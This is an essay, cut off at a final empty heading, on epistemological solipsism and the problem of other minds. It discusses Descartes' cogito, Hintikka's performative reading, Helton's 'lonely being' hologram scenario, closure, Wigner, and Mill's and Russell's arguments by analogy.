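# Epistemological solipsism, other minds and Wigner's friend

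## What epistemological solipsism claims

Epistemological solipsism is the view that I do not know that any mind other than my own exists, where "I" is whoever is considering the view. It is the sceptical answer to the problem of other minds, the question of how a person can know, or have good reason to believe, that other beings think and feel. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, no great philosopher has espoused solipsism. Philosophers study it because many people who would find its conclusion absurd accept its premises: that they know the contents of their own minds better than anything else, that feelings have no logical connection to a body or its behaviour, and that their experiences are private to them.

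### Four views with one name

Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, defines the view in nearly the words above, and notes that other writers use "solipsism" for something weaker (I do not know that others are conscious, though they may have beliefs and desires) or much stronger (my mind is the only thing in the universe). Epistemological solipsism also differs from three other kinds. Metaphysical solipsism holds that no mind other than mine exists. Conceptual solipsism holds that I cannot even form the thought of a mind other than mine. Methodological solipsism is the practice, in psychology and the philosophy of mind, of describing a person's mental states without assuming anything about the world around that person, including other people. A psychologist can follow this practice without doubting that other people have minds.

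| Kind | A sentence its holder would accept and the others need not |
|---|---|
| Epistemological | "You may well have a mind, but I do not know that you do." |
| Metaphysical | "I have a mind, and nobody else does." |
| Conceptual | "'Pain' means my pain, so I can make no sense of your having one." |
| Methodological | "To describe what you think, I need only look at what goes on inside you." |

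Metaphysical and conceptual solipsism each imply epistemological solipsism. If no other mind exists, I do not know that one does, because nobody can know a falsehood. If I cannot even think that another mind exists, I cannot know it either, because knowing something requires being able to think it, as Gomes (2011) points out in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*. Epistemological solipsism implies neither of the other two. It is therefore the most modest of the three and the hardest to refute. Showing that the idea of another mind makes sense, for example, does not show that anyone knows one exists.

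Someone can believe "mine is the only mind" without being a solipsist in the philosopher's sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sole survivor of a nuclear war, who might come to believe this from ordinary evidence. The survivor remembers other people and understands what it would be to meet another one. For that reason the encyclopedia reserves the word "solipsist" for the conceptual kind. That is stricter than common usage, but the example shows that the interesting question is what grounds I have for my belief, not how many minds exist.

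### Certainty, knowledge and justified belief

Epistemological solipsism is often summarised as the view that I can be sure only of my own mind. Taken literally, this is a claim about certainty, and few philosophers would dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes a common position of the mid-twentieth century: I cannot be certain that I am not alone, but I have good reason to believe that the people I meet think and feel as I do. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held this position. In the Open University's *Other Minds*, a filmed discussion with the philosopher Godfrey Vesey, Ayer defends the belief in other people's mental states as a reasonable hypothesis that explains their behaviour, then admits that he is, "alas", not certain that Vesey has a mind.

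An epistemological solipsist denies knowing that other minds exist, not just being certain of it, but can accept that the belief is justified. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of ten million has excellent grounds for believing that it will lose, yet many philosophers would say that this person does not know it will. The solipsist can likewise hold that belief in other minds is reasonable, perhaps overwhelmingly so, but falls short of knowledge. The claim that I have no good reason at all to believe in other minds is stronger and needs a further argument.

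How much these positions differ depends on what knowledge requires. The seventeenth-century French philosopher René Descartes looked for a foundation for knowledge that could not be doubted, and by that standard anyone who loses certainty also loses knowledge. By a looser standard, the solipsist has to say what we lack, besides certainty, that we would need in order to know that other minds exist. One candidate is the ability to rule out rival possibilities, which Helton uses in an argument. Suppose that you are an ordinary human being in an ordinary physical world, but everyone else is a hologram with no mental life. Super-intelligent machines that have since died out designed the holograms, which are perfect to sight, touch, hearing and smell. The first premise is that if you do not know that you are not in this "lonely being" scenario, then you do not know that other minds exist. The second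 is that you do not know that you are not in it. The conclusion is that you do not know that other minds exist.

The first premise rests on closure, the principle that if I know p, and know that p entails q, then I know or can know q. This seems unproblematic in daily life. A driver who knows that the car is on Morris Street can work out, and so know, that it is not on Witherspoon Street. Applied to other minds, closure means that I can know they exist only if I can know that the holograms do not surround me. Helton argues only that the conclusion is harder to refute than most philosophers assume, and does not endorse it.

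### My pain and yours

I mostly know my own mental states directly, but I know yours, if at all, through what you do and say. For example, I know that my tooth aches without checking my face in a mirror or listening to myself groan, but to judge whether yours aches, I rely on your groan, your swollen cheek and what you tell me. The asymmetry has exceptions, since friends sometimes notice that I am jealous before I do. Many philosophers think it gives rise to the problem of other minds.

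Many things are beyond my direct observation only because of my circumstances. I never saw the Battle of Hastings, for example, because I was born too late. Ayer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowed that chance may determine which events a person witnesses, but held that "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". No change in my circumstances would let me have your toothache as you have it, because whoever has it in that way is you.

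Ayer argues that telepathy would not solve the problem, because it "is no better than the telephone". Even if a link between us were so good that whenever your tooth ached I felt an ache of the same kind in the same place, the ache I felt would be mine. However vivid it was, I could not tell from the sensation that it matched one of yours, or that you had one at all, just as I cannot tell from a voice on the telephone that somebody at the other end means the words I hear. The Encyclopedia.com article *Other Minds* adds that before I trusted my telepathic impressions, I would want to know that they generally agree with what I learn by watching and listening to people. Telepathy would then depend on the ordinary evidence that it was meant to replace.

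Still, the asymmetry alone does not establish solipsism, because people know a great deal indirectly. *Scepticism About Other Minds* (Gomes 2013) includes the example of knowing about a neighbour's party from the contents of the recycling bin. The asymmetry does mean that I cannot know about your toothache by introspection, so if I claim to know about it, I must identify another way of knowing.

### What she feels, and whether she feels

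A colleague's silence may mean anger, tiredness or a bad connection, and it is easy to guess wrong. Anita Avramides, who has written a history of the problem of other minds, calls the doubt that grows out of such mistakes "thin" and contrasts it with a "thick" doubt about whether anyone else thinks or feels anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to stages of Descartes' own doubt. Descartes began with the observation that the senses sometimes deceive, just as the thin doubt begins with the observation that I am sometimes wrong about what another person feels. He ended with an evil demon who deceives him about the whole external world. The thick doubt needs a deception on that scale, by a demon or a mad scientist who has made everyone except me an automaton. Descartes at least glimpsed this possibility when, in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes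 to Other Minds*, he looked out of a window at men crossing the street and asked whether he saw more than "hats and coats which could conceal automatic machines".

Thin doubts about what other people feel, however many, do not add up to the thick doubt about whether they have minds at all. Even if everyone might be faking every feeling, it does not follow that there may be no other minds. A person who fakes pain must want to seem in pain and believe that groaning is the way to do it, and anyone with wants and beliefs has a mind. Gomes, who credits the point to Paul Snowdon, compares it with Descartes' discovery that the demon cannot deceive him about his own existence, since he must exist to be deceived. The possibility that other people are robots or holograms does support the thick doubt, because it does not require a desire to mislead.

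The distinction between knowing that others think and knowing what they think also helps to defend knowledge of other minds. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) draws attention to Nathalie Duddington, who argued in 1919 that people are aware of other minds as directly as they are of physical things. Duddington granted that such awareness leaves most of another person's thoughts hidden, but replied that seeing a table does not reveal its atoms either. Even someone who rejects her theory of perception can accept that I may know that you think without knowing what you are thinking. Similarly, if I already knew that you had feelings, a reliable telepathic link would tell me a good deal about which ones, though it would not help me establish that you had any.

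### How we know and whether we know

Someone who asks "How do you know that she is angry?" usually wants information and may not doubt that you know, whereas "Do we ever know such things?" is a sceptic's question. Gomes draws a similar distinction between two sceptical problems, one about the possibility of error and one about the sources of knowledge. He argues that the problem of sources is more interesting and closer to what early twentieth-century philosophers discussed.

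In the problem of error, the sceptic reasons from bad cases to good ones. Someone who seems angry to me may be angry (the good case) or not (the bad case). The sceptic says that if the two cases feel just the same to me, my evidence is the same in both, and that if my evidence is the same, my belief has the same standing in both. I plainly do not know that she is angry in the bad case, so I do not know it in the good case either. Each step has its critics, but Gomes complains that the argument has little to do with minds. It also threatens knowledge of tables if the bad case is a hallucination, and knowledge of history if the bad case is a world that began five minutes ago, complete with false memories.

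What Gomes calls the problem of sources does turn on something peculiar to minds, the asymmetry between my access to my own experiences and to yours. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Whoever knows something knows it by some means.
2. There is no means by which one person can know truths about another's mind.
3. We know truths about other people's minds.

The case for the second claim is by elimination. Introspection shows me only my own mind, perception seems to show me only your behaviour, and an inference from your behaviour to your mind may be too weak to give knowledge. The sceptic concludes that I don't know other minds, while most philosophers hold that I do and look for a means. I think this is the more serious challenge of the two, since a philosopher with a good general reply to demons and hallucinations would still have to explain how anyone finds out about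 someone else's toothache.

 

### Zombies and faux-folk

Zombies and automata are different, though writers who describe the thick doubt often use the words interchangeably. An argument that rules out one can leave the other possible. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that has no experiences but is a physical and functional duplicate of a conscious being. Being conscious here means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the subject. Your zombie twin has a cell-for-cell copy of your brain and says "ouch" when you would, but feels no pain. Helton notes that, on the usual view, a zombie still has beliefs, desires and a range of other mental states, none of them conscious.

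Helton's "faux-folk" seem to have a psychology but have none, conscious or unconscious, and they have no point of view. The holograms in the lonely being scenario are faux-folk. They need not duplicate anyone's body or brain, and on most theories of mind they could not, because a true duplicate of a thinking being would think. On these definitions, zombies are not faux-folk.

A proof that every physical duplicate of a conscious being must be conscious would rule out zombies but not holograms, which duplicate only the outside. If somebody proved instead that my neighbour really reasons, remembers and plans, then my neighbour would not be one of the faux-folk, but could still be a zombie. These possibilities are separate only if there can be belief without experience. A philosopher who holds that only conscious beings have beliefs will say that zombies have no minds either, and for that philosopher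 the second proof would rule out both.

### From the cogito to physics

The doubt that entered physics was the one about zombies, which concerns only experience. In his 1961 essay *Remarks on the Mind-Body Question*, the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote that most physical scientists had returned to the spirit of Descartes' "Cogito ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am"), which "recognises the thought, that is the mind, as primary". Laussy's *Wigner61a* reproduces this sentence, along with other extracts that give Wigner's reason. On Wigner's reading, quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the atomic scale, purports to provide only "probability connexions between subsequent impressions of the consciousness".

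This is doubtful as a description of the profession. In *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations of Quantum Theory*, Primas and Esfeld (1997) reply that working scientists are by and large realists who believe in an external world, and they trace Wigner's outlook to logical positivism and the Cartesian tradition. But anyone who does read the theory in Wigner's way shares Descartes' starting point and therefore his difficulty. If the predictions concern impressions of consciousness, we have to specify whose, and the only impressions I have are mine. Wigner recognised this problem. In the same essay, he holds that consciousnesses seem never to interact directly, so I can learn about another's only through the physical world, which restates the asymmetry. He also considers denying that a friend who makes an observation is conscious, but rejects this as "an unnatural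 attitude, approaching solipsism". He chose instead to accept that the friend's consciousness affects the physics.

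## What Descartes' cogito proves and what it leaves open

Descartes wanted to find something he could not doubt, and the first thing he found was his own existence. His *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) reaches this conclusion through three stages of doubt and states it as "I am, I exist". The sentence "I think, therefore I am", which philosophers call the cogito after its first word in Latin, comes from his other writings. The doubts extend to other people along with the rest of the world, and the cogito restores certainty only about Descartes' own existence.

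### Three stages of doubt

Descartes withholds assent from any opinion that is not entirely certain, just as he would if it were plainly false. Going through his opinions one by one would be endless, so he attacks the sources they come from. He begins with the senses, which have sometimes deceived him about small or distant things. Those errors give him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe with a sheet of paper in his hands.

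Next he considers dreams. He has often felt sure he was sitting by the fire when he was undressed in bed, and he can find no certain sign that distinguishes waking from sleeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* separates two doubts this can raise. One is that I may be dreaming now. The other is that even my waking experiences may come from some unknown faculty of my own mind, as dreams do, without help from outside objects. Arithmetic and geometry survive both doubts, because two and three make five whether I am awake or asleep.

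Finally, Descartes supposes that an all-powerful being makes him go wrong even when he adds two and three. He first wonders whether God might do this, but such deception seems contrary to God's goodness, so he supposes instead that a malicious demon deceives him. Descartes argues that atheists face the same doubt, because the less power they attribute to whatever produced them, the more likely it is that they are always mistaken.

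Descartes never raises a separate doubt about other people. By the Second Meditation he has persuaded himself that the universe contains "no sky, no earth, no minds, no bodies", and this general doubt already includes other minds.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce objected that such doubts are a pretence, because we do not feel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Descartes' behalf that his method only requires a doubt to undermine my justification for a belief, even if I still hold the belief. The same applies to other minds. I may be unable to believe that my sister is an automaton and still lack a proof that she is not.

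### Inference or act

Descartes argues that even the most cunning demon could not deceive him unless he existed. He concludes that "I am, I exist" is true every time he says or thinks it. Philosophers disagree about where this certainty comes from.

On the most obvious reading, the cogito is an inference from "I think" and "whatever thinks exists" to "I exist". In modern notation its form is B(a) → ∃x(x = a), meaning that if a has the property B, then something is identical to a. Descartes' contemporary Pierre Gassendi pointed out that "I walk, therefore I am" is just as good an inference. Descartes could answer that its premise is less certain, because I may only be dreaming that I walk, whereas doubting that I am thinking is itself thinking.

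Hintikka (2021), in *Cogito, ergo sum*, a translation of his 1962 article, objects that the inference from "I think" to "I exist" begs the question. Ordinary logic allows a name to replace *a* in B(*a*) only if the name refers to something that exists. Anyone who accepts "I think" as a case of B(*a*) has therefore already accepted "I exist". If we drop that requirement, the inference is no longer valid, since we could then say that Hamlet thought about many things, but it would not follow that he existed.

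Hintikka proposes that the cogito is fundamentally something a person does. A sentence p is "existentially inconsistent" for a person a to utter if "p, and a exists" is a contradiction. A newspaper could print "De Gaulle does not exist" after his death, but if de Gaulle said it himself, nobody who recognised him could believe it. "I do not exist" defeats itself in the same way whoever says it, and "I exist" verifies itself. Trying to convince myself that I do not exist fails for the same reason as trying to convince you, so the speaker needs no audience. On this reading, my thinking produces the certainty that I exist, rather than serving as a premise from which my existence follows.

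This explains two things that are puzzling if the cogito is an inference. Descartes says that he is certain of his existence only for as long as he is thinking, whereas a theorem stays proved when I stop thinking about it. We would expect this limit if the act of thinking supplies the certainty. It also explains why walking cannot replace thinking, since walking is not a way of trying to convince anyone of anything.

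Fred Feldman, among others, objected that this reading does not explain why failing to convince myself that I do not exist should make me certain that I do. It would if I also believed that I exist whenever I think, but relying on that belief makes the cogito an inference again. Hintikka later allowed that the cogito can be both an act and an inference, which seems right, since the act explains why I cannot sensibly deny my existence and the inference explains what I learn from that.

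The cogito does not prove that anyone else exists, whether it is read as an inference or as an act. If it is an inference, "You think, therefore you exist" is just as valid, but the cogito does not establish that you think. If it is an act, each person has to perform it for themselves. Anyone who says "I exist" verifies it by saying it, but when I hear those words from across the table, they could be coming from a recording.

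Hintikka mentions the sentence "You do not exist," which is also absurd to say, because if it is true, there is nobody to say it to. The absurdity shows only that when I speak to someone, I take it for granted that someone is there. It doesn't prove that another person exists, because I would take the same thing for granted if I were talking to a hologram.

### Thinking without an owner

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and aphorist, thought that Descartes had claimed too much even about himself. In the translation that *lichtenberg waste books* (2025) reproduces, he writes, "It thinks, we should say, just as one says, it lightnings". Nobody supposes that there is an "it" that does the lightning. When Lichtenberg looked inward, he found sensations, representations and thoughts, but no self that had them, and he concluded that we assume the "I" because we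 need it in practice. Russell (1945) makes the same objection in *Russell on the Cogito*, an extract from *A History of Western Philosophy*. He argues that Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts", since the word "I" is grammatically convenient but "does not describe a datum".

One reply is that thinking is an activity or a property, and that activities and properties must belong to something. The New World Encyclopedia's *Cogito ergo sum* notes that Descartes' conclusion follows if one accepts this picture of substances and their properties, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume and others reject. The reply is also awkward for Descartes because he promised to accept nothing that he could doubt, and a general theory of what properties need is much easier to doubt than the fact that I am thinking.

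The British philosopher Bernard Williams had a better reply. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that it is not. If both occur in one mind, that person is inconsistent, but if they occur in two, the two people only disagree. "It is thought that it is raining, and it is thought that it is not" describes both situations. To distinguish them, Lichtenberg has to say which thoughts go together, and the ordinary way to do that is to say who is thinking them.

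This shows that thoughts come in groups, but not that each group has an owner over and above the thoughts. Lichtenberg could agree to the groups, because he held that a self is only a series of connected thoughts and representations. Just after "I am, I exist", Descartes admits that he does not yet understand what this "I" is. If he means only that whatever is doing this thinking exists, he and Lichtenberg are close to agreeing. The dispute becomes serious when he calls himself a thinking thing, if a "thing" could outlast any particular thought.

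Lichtenberg's objection also applies to metaphysical solipsists, who call the only mind "mine". If introspection reveals no owner, that claim goes beyond what introspection shows. An epistemological solipsist can avoid the objection by restating the doubt: there is this thinking, and I do not know that there is any other.

### Two worlds with the same experiences

The cogito proves only that Descartes exists while he is thinking, and he allows that he might stop existing if he stopped thinking. It does not prove that he existed yesterday, because a demon could have made him a moment ago and supplied his memories. The argument is also in the first person, so it proves the existence only of whoever is going through it.

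The last limit is that the cogito concerns only thinking, though Descartes uses the word broadly to include doubting, willing and imagining, as well as seeming to see, hear and feel. If I am asleep, there may be no fire, but it is still true that I seem to feel warm. His body is not included, but he does not claim at this stage that he has no body. He explains in the preface that he meant only that he was aware of nothing besides thinking that belonged to his essence.

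From this starting point, no valid argument leads to another mind. To see why, let E be a complete description of my experiences, including everything that I ever see, feel, seem to remember or think. Let O be the claim that someone other than me has experiences. Now compare two possible worlds:

- In World A, E and O are both true. I take this to be the actual world.
- In World B, E is true and O is false. I have exactly the same experiences, but some faculty of my own mind produces them all, as it produces dreams, and nobody else has any.

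One claim entails another only if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. In World B, E is true and O is false, so E does not entail O. No part of E entails O either, because if a part did, the whole would too. Those parts include "I think" and every other premise about my experience alone.

Descartes' demon does not fit World B, because a demon who plots to deceive me is another mind. The demon would be enough if I wanted to show only that the people I meet might be mindless. World B has no minds except mine, so the explanation of my experiences has to come from the suggestion in the *Meditations* that I might be producing them myself.

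The argument depends on World B being possible. Philosophers who hold that nobody could have thoughts like mine without sharing a language with other people will deny this. Someone might also try to prove that other minds exist by adding premises about the physical world, such as that other people have brains like mine and groan when hurt. World B can't rule out such a proof, because its people are only dreams and the added premises are false there. I would instead need a world of zombies, where everyone's bodies and brains are the same but only I have experiences. Many philosophers who would grant that I could dream alone deny that zombies are possible, so this version of the argument is much more controversial.

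Even if World B is possible, I may still know that other minds exist. People learn that it has rained by looking at wet streets, even though someone might have hosed the streets down. The two worlds rule out a proof of other minds in the style of the cogito. Any other argument must either add a premise that is not about my own experience or reach a conclusion that its premises support but do not guarantee.

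### Descartes' own route to other people

Descartes never thought that he was alone. He reasoned to the existence of other people in three steps, each of which needs something that the cogito does not provide.

Descartes observes that a piece of wax loses its smell, shape and hardness near a fire, yet we judge that it is the same wax. He concludes that we grasp what it is with the mind and not with the senses. He gives the people outside his window as another example, since he sees only hats and coats and judges that they are people. This explains how he comes to believe that they are people. It does not show that he is right, and he was not trying to show that. He concludes from the discussion that he knows his own mind better than he knows any wax. To turn his judgement about the passers-by into knowledge, he would need a reason to trust it.

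In the Third Meditation, Descartes argues that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He applies this to his idea of an infinite and perfect being, which he says a finite mind could not have produced by itself, and infers that such a being exists and gave him the idea. God's mind is therefore the first, other than his own, whose existence he claims to prove. The argument does not extend to other people, because he admits that he could have put together his ideas of them from his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God, even if there were no other people in the world.

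According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Sixth Meditation then argues that God has given us an innate disposition to believe in a public world that corresponds to our ideas, and that, since God is no deceiver, such a world exists. Descartes had earlier refused to rely on this disposition because his natural impulses had misled him, but he now considers it trustworthy because God is honest.

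The encyclopedia calls the appeal to God a "desperate expedient", and few philosophers today would accept it. It depends on the principle about causes, the proof of God, and an explanation of why a God who does not deceive us lets us make mistakes. Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who read the *Meditations* before publication, found it circular: Descartes relies on what he clearly and distinctly perceives to prove that God exists, then relies on God to guarantee what he clearly and distinctly perceives. Even if every step works, the argument shows only that bodies exist, and Descartes still needs a reason to think that some of them have minds. He could say that God would not have given us a strong disposition to believe in other minds if there were none, but that is a second appeal to God's honesty.

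Descartes had already described a more practical method in Part Five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he gives two ways to tell real people from machines that look like us and copy our actions as far as possible. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain spot, but it could not put words together to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because he thinks a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is useful on every kind of occasion.

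Descartes can conclude that anything that fails these tests does not reason. To conclude that anything that passes them does reason, he needs the premise that no mere machine could pass, and he claimed only that it was impossible for all practical purposes for a machine to do so. The premise is less plausible now that programs can converse on almost any subject. The tests also assume that there is someone in front of me to talk to, which the demon hypothesis puts in doubt. Finally, they concern reason rather than experience, so a zombie would pass both. The argument is nonetheless an ancestor of the view that other minds are the best explanation of how people behave.

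### The lonely being

The demon takes away my body, my house and my friends, but a reply that restores my body and house need not restore my friends. In Helton's "lonely being" scenario, my body and the physical world are real, but the people and animals I meet are mindless holograms. Proving that I have hands or that tables exist would not show that this scenario is false.

Helton argued that I do not know that I am not in this scenario and therefore, by closure, do not know that other minds exist. This follows by closure only if the machines that designed the holograms have died out. If they survive, other minds exist even in the scenario, so knowing that other minds exist would not rule it out. Helton calls the version with surviving machines "near-solipsistic".

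Most objections are to the premise that I do not know that I am not in the scenario. According to behaviourism, anything disposed to behave like a thinking being has a mind. If this is right, the holograms have minds and the scenario is impossible. Helton replies that behaviourism is implausible for familiar reasons. We can imagine a machine that converses just like a person but, intuitively, does not think.

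Functionalism is harder to dismiss. It holds that to have a mind is to have states that respond to the world, affect one another and produce behaviour in the right ways. The holograms match a person in everything an observer can see, but they need not have inner states that affect one another in this way, so most functionalists can allow that they are mindless. A functionalist could rule out mindless holograms only by adding that the right outward behaviour guarantees the right inner states.

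Against this addition, Helton cites an example from the American philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a program that stores a sensible reply to every possible question at every possible point in a conversation. It talks as well as anyone, but it only looks up each reply in a list, so it seems odd to say that it understands what the words mean, or even their grammar. The list would be far too long for anyone to build such a program, but the argument only requires that the program be possible in principle.

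A third objection starts from the common view that an exact duplicate of a thinking being's brain would also think. If the holograms have duplicates of human brains, then they think, and if they don't, I could find that out by studying neuroscience. Helton accepts that they lack such brains but denies that I could find out, because holograms that are perfect to sight and touch could include perfect-looking brains. I would learn no more from a scan about what really produces their behaviour than I would from a conversation. I think this reply works, but it requires the scenario's designers to anticipate every instrument I might ever use.

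Even if the scenario is possible, it may be so far-fetched that I can dismiss it as a poor explanation of what I observe. Helton doubts that dismissing it is as easy as it looks.

### Giving up closure

Another way out is to reject closure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosophers Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske held that we can know things about the world, including what other people think and feel, without an answer to the radical sceptic.

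Nozick's theory shows how this could be. He proposed, roughly, that I know something only if I would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a colleague is shouting at me and I believe she is angry. If she had not been angry, she would not have been shouting and I would not have believed she was angry, so my belief passes. My belief that I am not in the lonely being scenario fails, because if I were in it, the holograms would still have convinced me that I was not. So I can know that she is angry without knowing that she is not a mindless hologram, even though being angry entails not being one.

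Many philosophers find rejecting closure unacceptable because it seems to allow what they call abominable conjunctions, such as "I know that the dress is red, but I do not know that it is not green." Similarly, I would have to say of my colleague, "I know that she is angry, but for all I know she has no feelings." Dretske answered that closure fails only in special cases. He held that knowledge carries over in everyday inferences about streets and dresses, but not to the denial of a sceptical scenario, because our ordinary ways of finding things out could never have established that denial.

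This reply faces another difficulty when used against solipsism. It protects my belief that my colleague is angry, but the solipsist is asking about the general claim that other minds exist. My belief in that claim passes Nozick's test only if I would not hold it if the claim were false, and that depends on what the world would then be like. If it would be a world without other people, I would notice that I was alone, and my belief passes. If it would be a world where the same people walked about without minds, I would notice nothing, and my belief fails. In that case I could know that she is angry without knowing that there are any minds besides mine, so the epistemological solipsist's conclusion would stand even though the argument for it had failed.

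One can also keep closure and reverse the argument: since I know that other minds exist, I know that I am not in the lonely being scenario. This follows the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who was more confident that he had hands than he was of any premise a sceptic could use to show otherwise. Helton asks whether "others have thoughts and feelings" is a fact of the same kind as "I have hands". Most people are at least as sure of the first, but I can look at my hands, whereas philosophers disagree about whether I can perceive another person's feelings.

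### What else goes with other minds

Helton argues that solipsism undermines far more than my knowledge of psychology, although it may look like a limited kind of scepticism. Call a belief "social" if its truth requires other minds to exist, and if a person could work this out by thinking about it. By closure, if I do not know that other minds exist, I do not know any of my social beliefs to be true.

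Some of these beliefs are obvious. In Helton's example, I meet my friend Marie at the grocery store, and she smiles, tells me about playing Frisbee in the park and mentions that her niece is having trouble at school. I conclude that she is happy to see me, that she enjoyed the game and that she is worried about her niece. If Marie is a hologram, all three beliefs are false.

Beliefs about what people do are also at risk, because many actions require an intention. If a squirrel runs after me while I am jogging and I do not notice, I move away from it, but I do not flee it. A hologram has no intentions, so it can move toward a departing bus but cannot chase it. If I cannot know that other people have minds, then I also cannot know that hundreds of thousands of Syrians fled the violence in their country, or that Dolly Parton pioneered a new approach to country music.

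Institutions are a more controversial case. If a country or a parliament exists partly because people recognise it, then I do not know that Botswana is a country unless I know that there are other minds. Some philosophers hold that institutions depend only on behaviour, not on attitudes such as recognition. On that view I might still know that Botswana is a country, unless the behaviour has to be that of beings with minds.

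Helton concludes that, for people like us, epistemological solipsism is a form of scepticism about the external world. Epistemologists do not require such scepticism to cover every part of the external world, rocks and rivers included. For example, they count it as a sceptical scenario if someone removed my brain five seconds ago and has been feeding it false experiences ever since, although I would still know that the Normans invaded England in 1066. Helton suggests that a scenario matters if it would deprive us of a great deal of valuable knowledge across many subjects, so a demon who deceived me only about the number of commas in the sentences I read would not merit philosophers' attention.

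"A great deal" is vague, as Helton acknowledges, and the conclusion depends on what a person believes. A hermit who thought only about the weather would lose little. The argument also relies on closure, so those who reject closure can reject the argument. I find it persuasive for those who accept closure, and the losses may extend beyond knowledge of people and institutions. Helton mentions that knowledge from testimony may be lost too. If I can learn something from being told it only when the speaker means to tell me, then I would also lose what I know only because others have told me, including most of what I know about rocks and rivers.

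## The argument by analogy

Most people, when they have to defend their belief in other minds, compare others with themselves. When I burn my hand, it hurts and I cry out. Other people have hands like mine and cry out when they burn them, so presumably it hurts them too. This argument by analogy was the standard answer to the problem of other minds until about the middle of the twentieth century. Its premises are about bodies as well as my own experience, and it is meant only to show that its conclusion is probable, so the mere possibility that I am dreaming everyone up does not refute it.

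### Mill's three links

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published the best-known version in 1865. He was answering Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the previous century, who had claimed that if a mind is only a series of feelings, I have no evidence that anyone else exists. Mill was defending roughly the view of the mind that Lichtenberg had held, and he wanted to show that it leaves the evidence for other people just as it was. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asks what evidence I have that the "walking and speaking figures" around me think and feel. His answer comes to this:

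1. In my own case, a change in my body (a burn) causes a feeling (pain), and the feeling causes outward behaviour (a cry).
2. In my own case, the change in my body would not cause the behaviour without the feeling.
3. Other people have bodies like mine, and the same changes lead to the same behaviour in them as regularly as in me.
4. So something in other people must link the change to the behaviour. Either it is a feeling, as in me, or it is something else and they are automata.
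5. If I suppose that it is a feeling, other people fall under a law that I already know to be true of me, and nothing requires me to suppose anything else.
6. So other people probably have feelings.

To support step 5, Mill pointed to Newton, who concluded that the same force keeps the planets in their orbits and makes an apple fall. Newton had to prove only that there was no need to suppose another force, not that no other force could keep the planets in orbit.

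The second premise is too strong. My hand jerks back from a hot pan before I feel any pain, so my body sometimes reacts to an injury without a feeling in between. Mill could limit the premise to more complicated behaviour, such as describing the pain to a doctor. But he would then have to say which behaviour needs a feeling, and my own case may not settle that.

According to the encyclopedia, Mill called analogies an "inferior degree of inductive evidence", useful for suggesting a hypothesis that further correlations then confirm. He thought the hypothesis of other minds is confirmed in this way, because everything else I observe people doing agrees with it.

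### Russell's postulate

Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, stated the principle behind the argument as an explicit assumption, the "postulate of analogy". Suppose that, whenever I can observe both A and B, I have reason to believe that A causes B. Then if I observe one but cannot tell whether the other occurred, the other probably did. For example, I can observe both anger and shouting only in my own case, where I find that anger makes me shout. If you shout, I can conclude from the postulate that you are probably angry.

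Russell did not try to prove this. It was one of five postulates he accepted because inferences that nobody seriously doubts depend on them. In *My Philosophical Development*, he explains that he needed them because of a result in the economist John Maynard Keynes's treatise on probability. Keynes found that favourable instances can bring a generalisation close to certainty only if it had some probability above zero before the first instance. The postulates are meant to supply that initial probability. Russell admitted that he had nothing to offer someone who starts from complete scepticism, but added that a consistent sceptic would have to give up more than other people. He once dreamt that he "remembered" how he and his colleague Whitehead had murdered the prime minister, Lloyd George. If memory can mislead like that, a solipsist who accepts only what is logically safe cannot be sure of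 having had a past.

Russell also had a reason for believing in other minds that does not rely on analogy. If two copies of a book agree word for word, they must have a common cause, which I can trace back through the printers to the author. Russell thought it incredible that the author's body could have written the book without any thoughts. The inference to a common cause is strong, but it would work just as well for two matching footprints, and it shows only that a body wrote the book. Russell relies on our finding the alternative incredible to conclude that the author had thoughts, and a solipsist will not accept that as an argument.

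### A conclusion nobody can check

*PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), a course handout, describes an example from the British philosopher John Wisdom. I see lights behind the blinds of the house opposite, hear the clatter of cups, and infer that the neighbours are having tea. I could check by crossing the road and looking. But if I infer from your groans that you are in pain, I cannot check by looking, and Wisdom thought we do not even know what looking would be.

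Ayer at first thought this was fatal, because "no argument can render probable a completely unverifiable hypothesis". He proposed instead that statements about other people's minds are about their behaviour, while statements about my own mind report private sensations. He later saw that this was incoherent, because if you said "I am in pain", you would mean that you had a sensation, but I would take you to mean something about your behaviour.

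Some defenders of the analogy replied that we accept claims about the past even though nobody can go back to check them. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson, who defended the argument in a 1972 article, thought that this reply fails because observing the past is at least logically possible. They asked instead why the possibility of checking should matter. Checking whether you were in pain could just as easily refute my conclusion as confirm it, so being unable to check leaves my evidence as strong as before. Hyslop adds in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that evidence I could get in future cannot change how good my present evidence is. If the lights and clatter next door make it 90 per cent likely that the neighbours are having tea, a locked front door does not change that likelihood.

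This answers the objection as Ayer put it, but being unable to check still weakens the inference. I trust the clatter of cups as a sign of tea because people have often heard cups and then seen tea. Nobody has ever compared another person's groan with that person's pain, so I do not know how often inferences of this kind succeed. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar complaint, that an analogy is acceptable only if it rests on a correlation that someone has established independently. Hyslop replies, correctly, that I have established one between my own mental states and my own behaviour, but this means that all the evidence comes from me.

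### Generalising from one case

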